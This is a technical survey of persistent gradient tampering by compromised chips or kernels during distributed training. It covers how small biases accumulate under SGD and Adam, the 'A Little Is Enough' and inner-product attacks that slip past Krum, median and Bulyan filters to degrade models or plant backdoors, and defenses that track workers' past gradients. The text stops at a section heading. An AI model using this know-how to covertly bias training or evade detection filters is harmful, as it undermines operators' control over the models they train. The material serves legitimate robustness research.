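# Small, persistent gradient tampering by compromised accelerators and kernels

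## How a small persistent bias differs from a single corrupted value

Training a neural network consists of many small corrections. At each step, software measures how far the network's output on a new batch of data is from the desired output. It then calculates how to change each parameter (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights) to reduce the error, and changes them slightly. Training a language model may take a hundred thousand such steps or more.

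Persistent gradient tampering adds a small error to the gradients, in roughly the same direction at every training step. Any single step need not look wrong. The error could come from an accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic of training (such as a GPU or TPU), or from a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on an accelerator, such as matrix multiplication. Two older lines of research are relevant. Computer scientists study Byzantine faults, in which members of a distributed system send arbitrary values through malice or malfunction, and how the system can cope with them. Hardware engineers study silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. The standard example is a single bit that flips from 0 to 1.

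Malicious chips are technically feasible. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, that researchers implanted in a commercial machine-learning accelerator. The circuit stays inactive until someone programs it in the field. It then replaces 30 parameters of a traffic-sign recognition model, 0.069% of the total, with the attacker's values. The trojan enlarges the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and adds no running time. It acts when a finished model runs, so an attacker who wants to shape a model during training has to tamper with the training step instead.

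### One training step

Large runs often use data-parallel training, in which each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the data. In a datacenter, a worker may be a group of accelerators. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the worker runs its data through the network and computes the loss, which measures the error. In the backward pass, the worker goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes.

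The workers then combine their gradients with an aggregation rule, usually the plain average. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as G = (1/N) × (G₁ + … + G_N) for N devices. Finally, the optimizer uses the average to update every parameter. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the average gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

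Kernels do the arithmetic at each of these points. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter language model in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Its forward pass used five matrix-multiplication kernels and its backward pass used ten. Other kernels add up gradients across machines, and others read and rewrite the optimizer's stored numbers. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, runs beneath the kernels. A compromised component at any of these levels could alter a value before the next operation uses it.

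When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside matrix multiplications, faults in the forward pass almost never had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass did, because a corrupted gradient feeds directly into the parameter update.

Healthy workers also compute different gradients because each processes different data, and this variation can hide a small error. The variation is called gradient noise, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, the amount of data used to compute a gradient. Aach and colleagues measured it in more than 400 training runs using the gradient noise scale. This scale is the variance of the gradient for a single unit of data, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise in the averaged gradient is about as long as the true gradient.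 For well-tuned GPT-style language models, the scale ended up between half a million and a million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is close to the batch sizes those runs used, so roughly half of the squared length of their averaged gradients is noise. With eight workers, the noise variance of a single worker's gradient is eight times that of the average.

### Isolated and shared compromise

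In an isolated compromise, a minority of workers run tampered hardware or code, such as one bad chip or one rack with altered firmware, and the rest compute correctly. In a shared compromise, all workers run the same tampered kernel, library or firmware. A datacenter operator normally installs the same software on thousands of machines, so an attack on the software's source produces a shared compromise. Untampered code can also produce a shared bias by accident, as rounding errors in the attention kernel FlashAttention have done.

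Research on Byzantine workers, which may send arbitrary values, deals with isolated compromise almost by definition, because it looks for aggregation rules that let an honest majority outvote the rest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that the error of any such rule can be unbounded once more than half of the workers are corrupt. That includes a shared compromise, in which every worker is corrupt.

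The attacker may want a worse model or a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that the model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) treats making the model worse as the less interesting aim, because the attacker gains no later benefit and the operator notices that training has failed. That is true when a run fails outright, but a model that is only slightly worse than it should be is much harder to notice, and a rival might well consider that result worthwhile.

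Planting a backdoor also requires more knowledge than degrading a model. Many directions of error will degrade a model, but a backdoor requires a particular change to the weights. That change depends on the architecture and the current weights, so a tampered kernel would need that information or some way to compute it.

### How the bias outgrows the noise

Take one worker and one direction in the space of parameters. The direction can be a single parameter or a fixed mixture of many. Suppose that the worker's gradient along this direction has noise of standard deviation s at each step, independent from one step to the next, and that tampering adds a constant b. Over T steps the noise partly cancels, and its sum has a typical size of s√T. The bias always has the same sign, so its sum is bT. The two are equal when

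T = (s/b)².

If the bias b is 0.01s, a hundredth of the noise, it is too small to see in any one step. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated bias equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, which is still weak evidence. Reaching three standard deviations takes 90,000 steps, and reaching five takes 250,000.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe the same mechanism in attacks by Byzantine workers, where perturbations too small to detect in a single round accumulate over many. Accumulation can also help the defender. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense that sums each worker's gradients over a window of steps and excludes workers whose sum strays too far, with a threshold that grows as the square root of the window length.

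So far the observer knows which direction to check. An operator who merely suspects tampering has to test all d parameters together. One way is to add up the gradient errors over T steps and take the squared length of the sum. Measured in units of s²T, noise alone gives a squared length of about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), if every parameter has the same independent noise. The bias adds T(b/s)². That addition reaches one standard deviation when

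T = √(2d) × (s/b)².

For a billion parameters, √(2d) is about 45,000, so the 10,000 steps become roughly 450 million. Altenbernd and colleagues consider 100,000 steps a realistic pretraining schedule.

A better statistical test will not remove the operator's need for many samples. For Gaussian noise, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that every test needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √d divided by the square of the shift, where d is the number of parameters. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) reaches that rate with a short procedure that averages two separate sets of samples, multiplies the averages parameter by parameter, and checks whether the sum of the products is far from zero. Only prior knowledge about the shift's direction, such as a reason to suspect a particular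 layer, would make the problem easier.

Both formulas also assume that the observer can subtract the true gradient, which nobody knows. In an isolated compromise, the average of the other workers' gradients is a good substitute, because they are computed at the same parameters and averaging a thousand of them leaves little noise. In a shared compromise, every worker has the same error, so subtracting the average removes the bias along with the gradient, and comparing workers cannot reveal the bias no matter how many steps are recorded.

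The model itself only receives the average. With n workers, the noise in the average is s/√n. If one worker is biased, the bias in the average is b/n, and the ratio of bias to noise is b/(s√n). If all are biased, the bias stays at b and the ratio is b√n/s. For n = 1,024, the square root is 32:

| Bias on each affected worker | Workers affected | Bias-to-noise ratio of the average | Steps until summed bias equals summed noise |
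|---|---|---|---|
| b = s | 1 | 0.031 | 1,024 |
| b = s | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |
| b = 0.01s | 1 | 0.0003 | about 10 million |
| b = 0.01s | 1,024 | 0.32 | about 10 |

The ratios for one worker and for all workers differ by a factor of n, and the numbers of steps by n². A one-percent bias on a single worker among 1,024 stays below the noise for longer than any ordinary run. The same bias in a kernel that every worker uses exceeds the noise in about ten steps. An attacker who controls only one worker therefore needs a much larger bias, which can be detected sooner in that worker's own gradients if someone keeps them. The last column measures the effect on training, not detection in the shared case, where the operator has no clean gradient to compare with.

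Limiting the length of the gradient does not prevent a bias this small. In a billion-parameter model with equal noise in every direction, the full noise vector is about 32,000 times as long as the noise along one direction, and a bias of 0.01s is about three ten-millionths of that length. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers such a limit for training on an untrusted GPU, where a protected processor checks the length of every gradient the GPU returns. With this check, the returned gradient can differ from the honest one by at most slightly more than twice the permitted length. This rules out an unbounded update in a single reply, but the paper concedes that the adversary "may still bias the optimization trajectory".

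### What limits the drift

The sum of the biases grows without limit, but the resulting shift in the weights can stay bounded. The standard simplified model, which *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) also uses, treats the loss as quadratic. Along a direction of curvature h, a weight at displacement x from the minimum has gradient hx. If a constant bias b is added to the gradient, SGD settles where hx + b = 0, at a distance |b|/h from the true minimum. This takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps, where η is the learning rate. Before then, the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps.

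On a quadratic loss, a constant gradient bias b shifts the minimum by b/h along a direction of curvature h, so the shift is largest in flat directions. A bias of 0.001 causes a shift of 0.001 where the curvature is 1, and a shift of 1 where the curvature is 0.001. The resulting increase in loss, b²/(2h), is also larger in flatter directions. Flat directions seem to be common. Balles and Hennig cite measurements in which most curvatures were close to zero and a few were very large, although they call the evidence about real networks far from conclusive. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on curvature for aggregation rules that use no information from earlier steps.

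Noise also shifts the weights, but its effect levels off at a jitter of about s√(η/2h) around the minimum. The growth law then becomes a condition on curvature: the shift from the bias exceeds the jitter when 1/(ηh), the approximate number of steps SGD takes to settle in a given direction, is greater than half of (s/b)². For b = 0.01s, this happens in directions where SGD takes more than 5,000 steps to settle.

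Language models have mostly used a different optimizer, Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. These averages are the optimizer state. At each step the optimizer computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

parameter ← parameter − η × m/√v,

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero and a correction for the first steps. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Dividing by √v cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so each step is at most about as large as the learning rate.

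Balles and Hennig rewrite the step as a sign multiplied by a factor that shrinks as noise grows relative to the mean gradient; *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reaches a similar reading by another route. In a flat direction, where the true gradient is near zero, the bias is the mean gradient. The average step is then about

η × b/√(s² + b²),

where b and s now stand for the bias and the noise of the averaged gradient. With the one-percent bias and 1,024 workers from the table, a shared compromise moves the parameter by about 0.30 learning rates per step. An isolated one moves it by 0.0003. Once the bias is well above the noise, making it larger gains the attacker almost nothing. The absolute size of the gradients drops out, so a parameter with tiny gradients is as easy to push as one with large gradients, if the ratio of bias to noise is the same.

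In a curved direction, Adam also settles near b/h, where the mean gradient is zero. In flat directions, the weight decay in AdamW, the common variant of Adam, limits the drift by shrinking every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each step. The decay balances the bias once the parameter has moved by b/(λ√(s² + b²)). *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models, which puts the limit at about 0.1 for a ratio of 0.01 and at about 3 for the shared case above.

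Reaching that limit takes time. *Power Lines* (2025) treats the weights under AdamW as a moving average of past updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 50,000 steps for η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.1. Altenbernd and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for their largest model, but a λ of only 0.01. Reaching the limit would then take half a million steps, five times the length of their schedule, so weight decay would hardly restrain the drift. In the noisy bowl model of *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), an initial offset decays over the same timescale while the noise levels off. A persistent bias does not decay, because every step renews it.

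Adam is no longer universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains most of its weights with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running total of gradients (momentum) per weight matrix and rescales it so that all its independent components have about equal strength. The model still uses AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few smaller parts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also replaces Adam in the embeddings and the output layer, with another method that stores only momentum. The formula with b/√(s² + b²) does not hold for these optimizers, though weight decay still applies to the Muon weights.

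These simplified models all treat each direction separately and assume a bowl-shaped loss and independent noise of constant size. In a real run, the noise changes during training, the learning rate falls, and a shift in one weight alters the gradients of others, so the formulas give only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Tampering with the optimizer's averages

An attacker could leave the gradients alone and write to the optimizer state. If a compromised kernel adds a small amount c to m once, the addition shrinks by a tenth at each later step. Half is gone after seven steps and 99% after 44. In total, the addition moves the parameter about ten times as far as it did in the first altered step, and then its effect ends.

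To sustain the effect, the kernel has to keep writing to m. If it adds c at every step, the offset in m settles at 10c, the same as with a gradient bias of 10c. Writing directly to m has one advantage for the attacker, which is that it bypasses v. The usual cap on Adam's step assumes that m and v come from the same gradients, so it no longer holds when only m changes.

A change to v lasts longer. With β₂ = 0.999, half of it remains after about 700 steps and 1% after 4,600. Many language-model runs use a lower value. Aach and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95 for their GPT runs, which leaves 1% after 90 steps. Since v only sets the size of the steps, quadrupling it halves them without pushing the parameter in any direction. Repeated writes to v could slow or speed up the learning of chosen parameters.

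A single corrupted gradient can permanently damage v. Altenbernd and colleagues turned off gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large, and injected faults into the backward pass. One corrupted gradient drove v to infinity, where it stayed, and the optimizer stopped updating the affected parameters. Training stalled as a result, which any operator would notice.

### One flipped bit

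Many accelerators train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the leading digits. Flipping exponent bit j multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2^j if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1 (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*), so flipping bit 0 doubles or halves the value, and flipping bit 5 changes it by a factor of about four billion. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, only exponent bits had measurable effects, and faults in the backward pass raised the length of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

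Such an error is enormous for one step and then it is over. Under SGD, a single gradient error that moves a weight as far as 10,000 steps of a 0.01s bias would have to be 100 times the noise in that direction. Under Adam, sheer size does not even help. The huge gradient enters v as well as m, and with the default settings the total displacement cannot exceed roughly 32 learning rates, however large the error. A bias of one percent of the noise in the averaged gradient moves a flat direction by about 100 learning rates in 10,000 steps. (A flip in a stored weight bypasses the optimizer, and this ceiling does not apply to it.)

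Altenbernd and colleagues also varied how long faults lasted and how often they occurred. Their 60-million-parameter model, trained for 1,000 steps, reached a loss of 4.30 without faults. A fault in one step left the loss at 4.30, and a fault in nine consecutive steps raised it to 4.35. Frequency made a larger difference. The loss was 4.33 with a fault in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault at every step. The optimizer recovers between errors if they are far enough apart. The faults were coarse bit flips on a single GPU, and no attacker chose their direction, so the results support the claim that repetition matters but do not test the growth law for a small bias.

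The same researchers propose a detector that looks for a sudden change in the size of the parameter updates from one step to the next. A flipped exponent bit often causes such a change. A constant bias causes only one change, when it begins, and that change is well within the normal variation.

Brief and lasting errors are harder to separate in a real network than in the formulas. Xia and colleagues corrupted values inside two small language models and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Most faults in the forward pass caused a visible disturbance that later, clean updates gradually removed. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Those runs had faults in one percent of their steps, so they fall somewhere between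 a single flip and a persistent bias.

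## The "A Little Is Enough" attack: hiding a bias inside gradient noise

The first defenses against Byzantine workers dealt with large errors. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that plain averaging fails against a single corrupt worker. If the other workers send gradients V₁ to Vₙ₋₁, the corrupt worker can make the average equal any vector U by sending nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁). To move the average far, that gradient has to lie far from all the others. Blanchard and colleagues therefore designed an aggregation rule that ignores distant gradients, and until 2019 most work on the problem assumed that an attacker had to send distant values to do harm.

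As early as 2018, Yin, Chen and colleagues warned in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate values from corrupt workers are hard to detect and can still significantly reduce performance. They also proved that, for bowl-shaped losses, no algorithm can reduce the error below roughly the fraction of corrupt workers times the noise of one worker.

### Four rules for discarding outliers

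Suppose seven workers each report a gradient for one parameter. Six are honest and send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The seventh is corrupt and sends 100. The six honest values average 1.03, but all seven average 15.2.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value, here 1.1. The result would be the same if the corrupt worker sent a million.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, removing the k largest and k smallest values and averaging the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, the result is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.4)/5 = 1.12. Like the median, it needs an honest majority.

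Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole gradients. If up to f workers may be corrupt, each gradient gets the score

score(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to gᵢ.

Krum uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update and discards the rest. It requires n > 2f + 2. In the example, each score is the sum of squared distances to the four nearest neighbors. The value 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15, while 100 scores about 39,000.

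*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes how a distance over many parameters can hide a large error in one of them. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the gradient noise in each has standard deviation s. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about two million s². An error of 50s in a single parameter adds only 2,500 s², which is within the distance's normal variation.

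The same paper proposes Bulyan, which first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the gradient Krum picks into a selection set, until the set holds n − 2f gradients. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f values closest to the set's median. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating one corrupt worker takes at least seven workers in total. In a simplified version that selects the five gradients with the lowest Krum scores at once, the set in the example is 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The three values closest to the median average 1.1.

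These rules work well against a value of 100, but their guarantees are weaker when honest gradients are noisy. With eight workers, one of them corrupt, the proof for Krum requires the true gradient to be at least 4.4 times as long as the noise in one worker's gradient. At the language-model batch sizes that Aach and colleagues measured, the noise is instead about 2.8 times as long as the true gradient, which exceeds the limit roughly twelvefold. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a condition of this kind as the only verifiable one in the literature for this type of guarantee. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) finds the same dependence on noise across robust rules. One way to reduce the noise is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients.

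### How the attack works

Baruch and colleagues exploited this noise. Their corrupt workers first compute honest gradients on their own data and pool them. For each parameter, they estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation s across workers. All of them then report the same value,

μ + z × s,

where z is a small number that the attacker chooses. They do not need to see the honest gradients, because all workers draw their data from the same distribution. Since z and s are positive, the shift has the same sign at every step. It is a persistent bias of size b = zs, and it accumulates as the growth law describes. (In their setup, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, which changes only the sign and scale of the shift for a single SGD step.)

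The attacker chooses z to give the largest shift that still makes the corrupt workers' value the median. With 50 workers, a majority is 26, so an attacker who controls 24 needs two honest workers whose values lie beyond the shifted value. The paper divides the number of other workers, 48, by 50 to get 0.96, then finds the point below which 96% of a normal distribution lies, which is z = 1.75.

The calculation is slightly too optimistic. Only the 26 honest workers' values vary at random, so the relevant fraction is 24/26, or 0.92, and z is about 1.43. A conference reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' paper wrote the condition this way. At z = 1.75, two or more of the 26 honest values lie beyond the shift only about 28% of the time. The attack loses little effect when fewer do, because with 24 corrupt values on one side, the median is still either the shifted value or one of the highest honest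 values.

The shifted value can be closer to the mean than many honest ones. For a single parameter, about 8% of honest values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, and 32% lie more than one. The effect is much stronger for whole gradients. An honest gradient has noise in every parameter, so with a million parameters it lies about 1,000 × s from the mean. The corrupt gradient lies 1,000 × z × s from the mean, so if z is below 1, it is closer than practically every honest gradient.

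Krum favors the corrupt gradients because they are identical. With d parameters and independent noise, the squared distance is about 2ds² between two honest gradients, (1 + z²)ds² between an honest and a corrupt one, and zero between two corrupt ones. Suppose 12 of 51 workers are corrupt and z = 1. Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbors, and selects the one with the lowest score. In units of ds², an honest gradient scores 37 × 2 = 74. A corrupt one has 11 identical neighbors and 26 honest ones, so it scores 26 × 2 = 52, and Krum selects it.

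Bulyan has the same problem because its first stage can select all 12 corrupt gradients while discarding honest ones. This raises the corrupt share from 12 of 51 to 12 of 27, or 44%, before the second stage begins. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) later found the same effect in federated learning, where Bulyan did worse against this attack than either of its two components alone.

### Results on small image classifiers

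Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two small networks. One had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 96.1% accuracy. The other had about a million parameters and sorted small color photographs from CIFAR10 into ten classes with 59.6% accuracy. They split the training data among 51 workers.

"A Little Is Enough" first measured the damage from an undiluted shift by applying it to all workers under plain averaging. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced accuracy to 89.0% on MNIST and 28.4% on CIFAR10, and a shift of one standard deviation reduced it to 82.4% and 20.9%.

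"A Little Is Enough" also reports that corrupting 20% of the workers, with z = 1, reduced CIFAR10 accuracy by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These drops must be relative, since the model started at 59.6% accuracy and could not have lost 66 percentage points. Krum therefore ended at about 20%, almost the same as when every worker was corrupt, because it repeatedly selected a corrupt gradient. Even with 5% of workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

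Krum also did worst on MNIST, with 12 corrupt workers and z = 1.5, and it again chose the corrupt gradient. The simple distance calculation above predicts that Krum stops choosing the corrupt gradient at a z of about 1.36, so real gradient noise evidently differs from the independent, equal-sized noise that the calculation assumes.

Plain averaging performed best in both tests because honest workers diluted the shift. On MNIST, the average moved by only about 0.36 standard deviations. But averaging offers no protection against a worker that sends huge values, and Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker could assign one worker to send them in case the operator uses no filter.

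To plant the backdoor, the corrupt workers train a copy of the model on the backdoor task in each round, with a penalty for moving away from the mean parameters. They then limit each change to at most z standard deviations. Adding a constant would not be enough, because the direction depends on the current model. Baruch and colleagues used 12 corrupt workers and z = 0.2, far less than in the other tests.

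In one version, the backdoor was a single image that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. The model gave the attacker's answer more than 95% of the time, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 5.4 points on CIFAR10. In the other version, the trigger was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the top left corner of any image. The table shows the CIFAR10 results for this second version, next to accuracies calculated from the drops reported above.

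| Aggregation rule | Accuracy with constant shift (20% corrupt, z = 1) | Accuracy with backdoor (12 of 51 corrupt, z = 0.2) | Images with trigger that get the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Averaging does not reliably prevent backdoors either. With z raised to 1 on MNIST and more weight on the backdoor task, the trigger worked on every image under plain averaging, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%.

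One reviewer asked whether the result was a tautology, since it shows that defenses fail outside the assumptions of their proofs. The objection is logically fair, but ordinary training on two very simple datasets already violated those assumptions in the experiments, and the operator cannot reduce gradient noise without the extra computation of larger batches. The reviewers' complaint about scale is more serious. The published version of "A Little Is Enough" added only CIFAR100, another set of small photographs, where the backdoor did reduce accuracy.

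### Inner-product manipulation

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) described a second attack, which uses a different direction. They pointed out that progress depends on the aggregate and the true gradient pointing in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) is not negative. A bound on the distance between them does not guarantee this. Near the end of training the true gradient is short, so an aggregate can be close to it and still point the wrong way.

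In this attack, corrupt workers send −ε times the average honest gradient, where ε is positive. Xie and colleagues give a small example for Krum. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three corrupt workers all send −0.1. The corrupt value scores 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304. Krum selects the value with the lowest score, so it picks −0.1 and the parameter moves the wrong way.

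Attacking the median requires a different setting, in which all the corrupt values lie beyond the honest ones on the wrong side. This pushes the median to the edge of the honest range. Xie and colleagues prove that with 12 corrupt workers out of 25, an attacker can reverse the expected update if the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter. The attack becomes easier as training proceeds because the gradient shrinks while the noise persists.

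They confirmed both attacks on CIFAR10 with 25 workers. Krum failed with 11 corrupt workers when ε was between 0.1 and 1, but resisted when ε was 10. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against reversed gradients, but scaled them to a large length, which Krum handles well. Training with the median made no progress with 12 corrupt workers, even when those workers sent only zeros.

Plain averaging is again less sensitive. With 11 of 25 workers corrupt and ε = 0.1, the average becomes (14 − 1.1)/25, or about 0.52, times the honest average. SGD then takes steps about half as large, still in the right direction. Adam cancels a constant scale factor, so it would be almost unaffected. To reverse the average, the attacker needs an ε above 14/11, or about 1.27. The reversed gradient also changes direction whenever the true gradient does, so unlike the shift of Baruch and colleagues, it does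 not push the weights steadily in one direction.

### The attacks as benchmarks

The 2019 experiments are now outdated as tests of real training, but researchers still use both attacks to evaluate new defenses. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) runs them with ten honest workers and one, three or five corrupt ones, on MNIST and CIFAR10. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) uses 20 workers, eight of them corrupt, and still includes the coordinate-wise median among its aggregation rules. Researchers also still study extensions of Krum, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that one of them, MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer, is robust.

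Tests on language models have begun, but they use a modified version of the attack. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters with up to 176 untrusted workers, where different workers held different layers and passed intermediate results to one another. One of their attacks replaces those results with the mean plus a bounded multiple of the standard deviation, but multiplies the second term by random noise. This makes the change hard to spot, but it also removes the constant direction that lets a bias accumulate. Their detector caught strong attacks more often than weak ones.

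Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, used the constant direction for a benign purpose. They studied federated fine-tuning, in which data owners train a shared language model without handing over their data. An owner who trains on watermarked text can later test whether a model learned from it. Several existing watermarks made the updates stand out, and a recent filter, RandEigen, removed them. Huang and colleagues then adjusted the watermarked updates to resemble clean ones. The remaining deviation was small but consistent, so it survived each round and accumulated. With 13.3% watermarked data, the chance of seeing such a strong signal in a model that had not trained on the text was about 5 in 100 billion. A persistent bias can therefore get past a far better filter than Krum, at least when someone recomputes it carefully in every round.

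### What carries over to a datacenter

Both 2019 attacks assume a server that receives a separate gradient from each worker and tries to discard the bad ones. In large training runs, accelerators usually add up gradients as they pass partial sums to one another, so no machine holds the full set. For 1,024 workers and a billion parameters, storing the separate gradients in a 16-bit format would take about two terabytes per step, and Krum would have to compute more than half a million distances between them. If the operator simply averages the gradients, the attacker has no filter to evade.

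The attack on the median or trimmed mean also needs many corrupt workers that coordinate, so one bad chip cannot carry it out. With normally distributed noise, a single corrupt worker among 1,024 can move the median by at most about 1.25s/1,024, however extreme its value. Krum is the exception because it selects one worker's gradient and uses it undiluted. If the corrupt worker can estimate the mean gradient well, perhaps by using more data than the others, it can submit that estimate shifted by 0.5s and be selected at almost every step. A worker that adds the shift to its own noisy gradient gains no such advantage. An operator who uses Krum to guard against one rogue machine could therefore end up with a bias a thousand times larger than under averaging.

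All four rules also evaluate each step separately. SafeguardSGD, the defense by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, addresses this weakness for isolated compromise by summing each worker's gradients over time.

In a shared compromise, tampered code could apply the shift on every worker without communication between them. A kernel that performs the optimizer step could also derive a suitable size for the shift from Adam's v, without pooling gradients.

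The runs in which Baruch and colleagues shifted the gradients of all 51 workers are the closest match to this case. But the smallest shift they tested on all workers, 0.5 standard deviations, was about 3.6 times the noise in the workers' average, and it halved CIFAR10 accuracy, which an operator would notice.

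## Defenses that remember each worker's past gradients

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean combine the gradients of a single step and then start afresh. If two workers swapped the gradients they sent, the result would not change. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can fully protect a training run. For each such rule there is a training problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

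q × s²/h,

where q is the fraction of corrupt workers, s is the standard deviation of one worker's gradient noise, and h is the curvature of the loss. Training for longer does not reduce this error.

### Why one step contains too little information

The proof uses two training problems in which the server receives the same gradients and only the senders differ. Suppose each problem has one parameter x and 1,000 workers, at most 60 of them corrupt.

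In the first problem, every worker is honest, but a few training examples are rare and very informative. At each step, a worker has a 1% chance of drawing one, and it reports hx − 10s if it does and hx otherwise. The mean gradient is hx − 0.1s, so the minimum is at x = 0.1s/h. The second problem has no rare examples. Honest workers always report hx, so the minimum is at zero, but at each step about ten corrupt workers report hx − 10s.

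In both problems, the server receives about 990 copies of hx and ten copies of hx − 10s. If it discards the ten outliers, it ignores real data in the first problem. If it averages them in, the corrupt workers in the second problem impose a constant bias of 0.1s. A compromise between the two leaves some error in both problems.

Records of which worker sent each gradient remove the ambiguity. If all 1,000 workers are honest, each sends an outlier about once every 100 steps. In the second problem, 60 corrupt workers together send ten outliers per step, so each sends one about every six steps, and the other 940 send none. A few hundred steps of records are enough to distinguish the two cases.

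The theorem applies only if at least 4(1 + ln T) workers are corrupt in a run of T steps. That is about 50 workers for 100,000 steps, so the theorem does not cover one or two bad chips. Keeping a record of past gradients avoids the bound only if the same workers stay corrupt throughout the run, because the bound holds for every algorithm when different workers can be corrupt at each step.

An experiment confirms that the damage comes from the constant direction. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, ran the "A Little Is Enough" attack against the trimmed mean on CIFAR10, then repeated it with the sign of the shift reversed at every step. The shifts were equally large, but they canceled, and the model trained normally. In the original attack, the shifts at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

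### Worker momentum

Larger batches would shrink the noise that hides a bias, but Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that each worker would need a batch proportional to T at every one of the T steps. Karimireddy and colleagues instead use worker momentum, in which worker i sends the server the running average

mᵢ ← β mᵢ + (1 − β) gᵢ

of its gradients gᵢ. This average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. Independent noise partly cancels in it, and its standard deviation falls to s × √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). A constant bias b stays at b.

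| β | Steps in the average, roughly | Noise in one worker's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23s |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07s |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02s |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 0.01s |

The last column also gives the size of the bias that equals the noise. A shift of 0.5s is unremarkable in a single gradient, but at β = 0.99 it is seven standard deviations. A bias of 0.01s needs a memory of about 5,000 steps to equal the noise, in line with the growth law.

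With such a long memory, the older gradients go out of date because the parameters move while the average accumulates. The convergence proof therefore ties 1 − β to the learning rate, and both shrink as 1/√T. Up to constants, a run of 100,000 steps would have a memory of about 300 steps. With these settings, the average squared gradient falls toward zero as √(s²(1/n + q)/T) for n workers, so the corrupt workers slow training but no longer cause a permanent error.

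### Centered clipping

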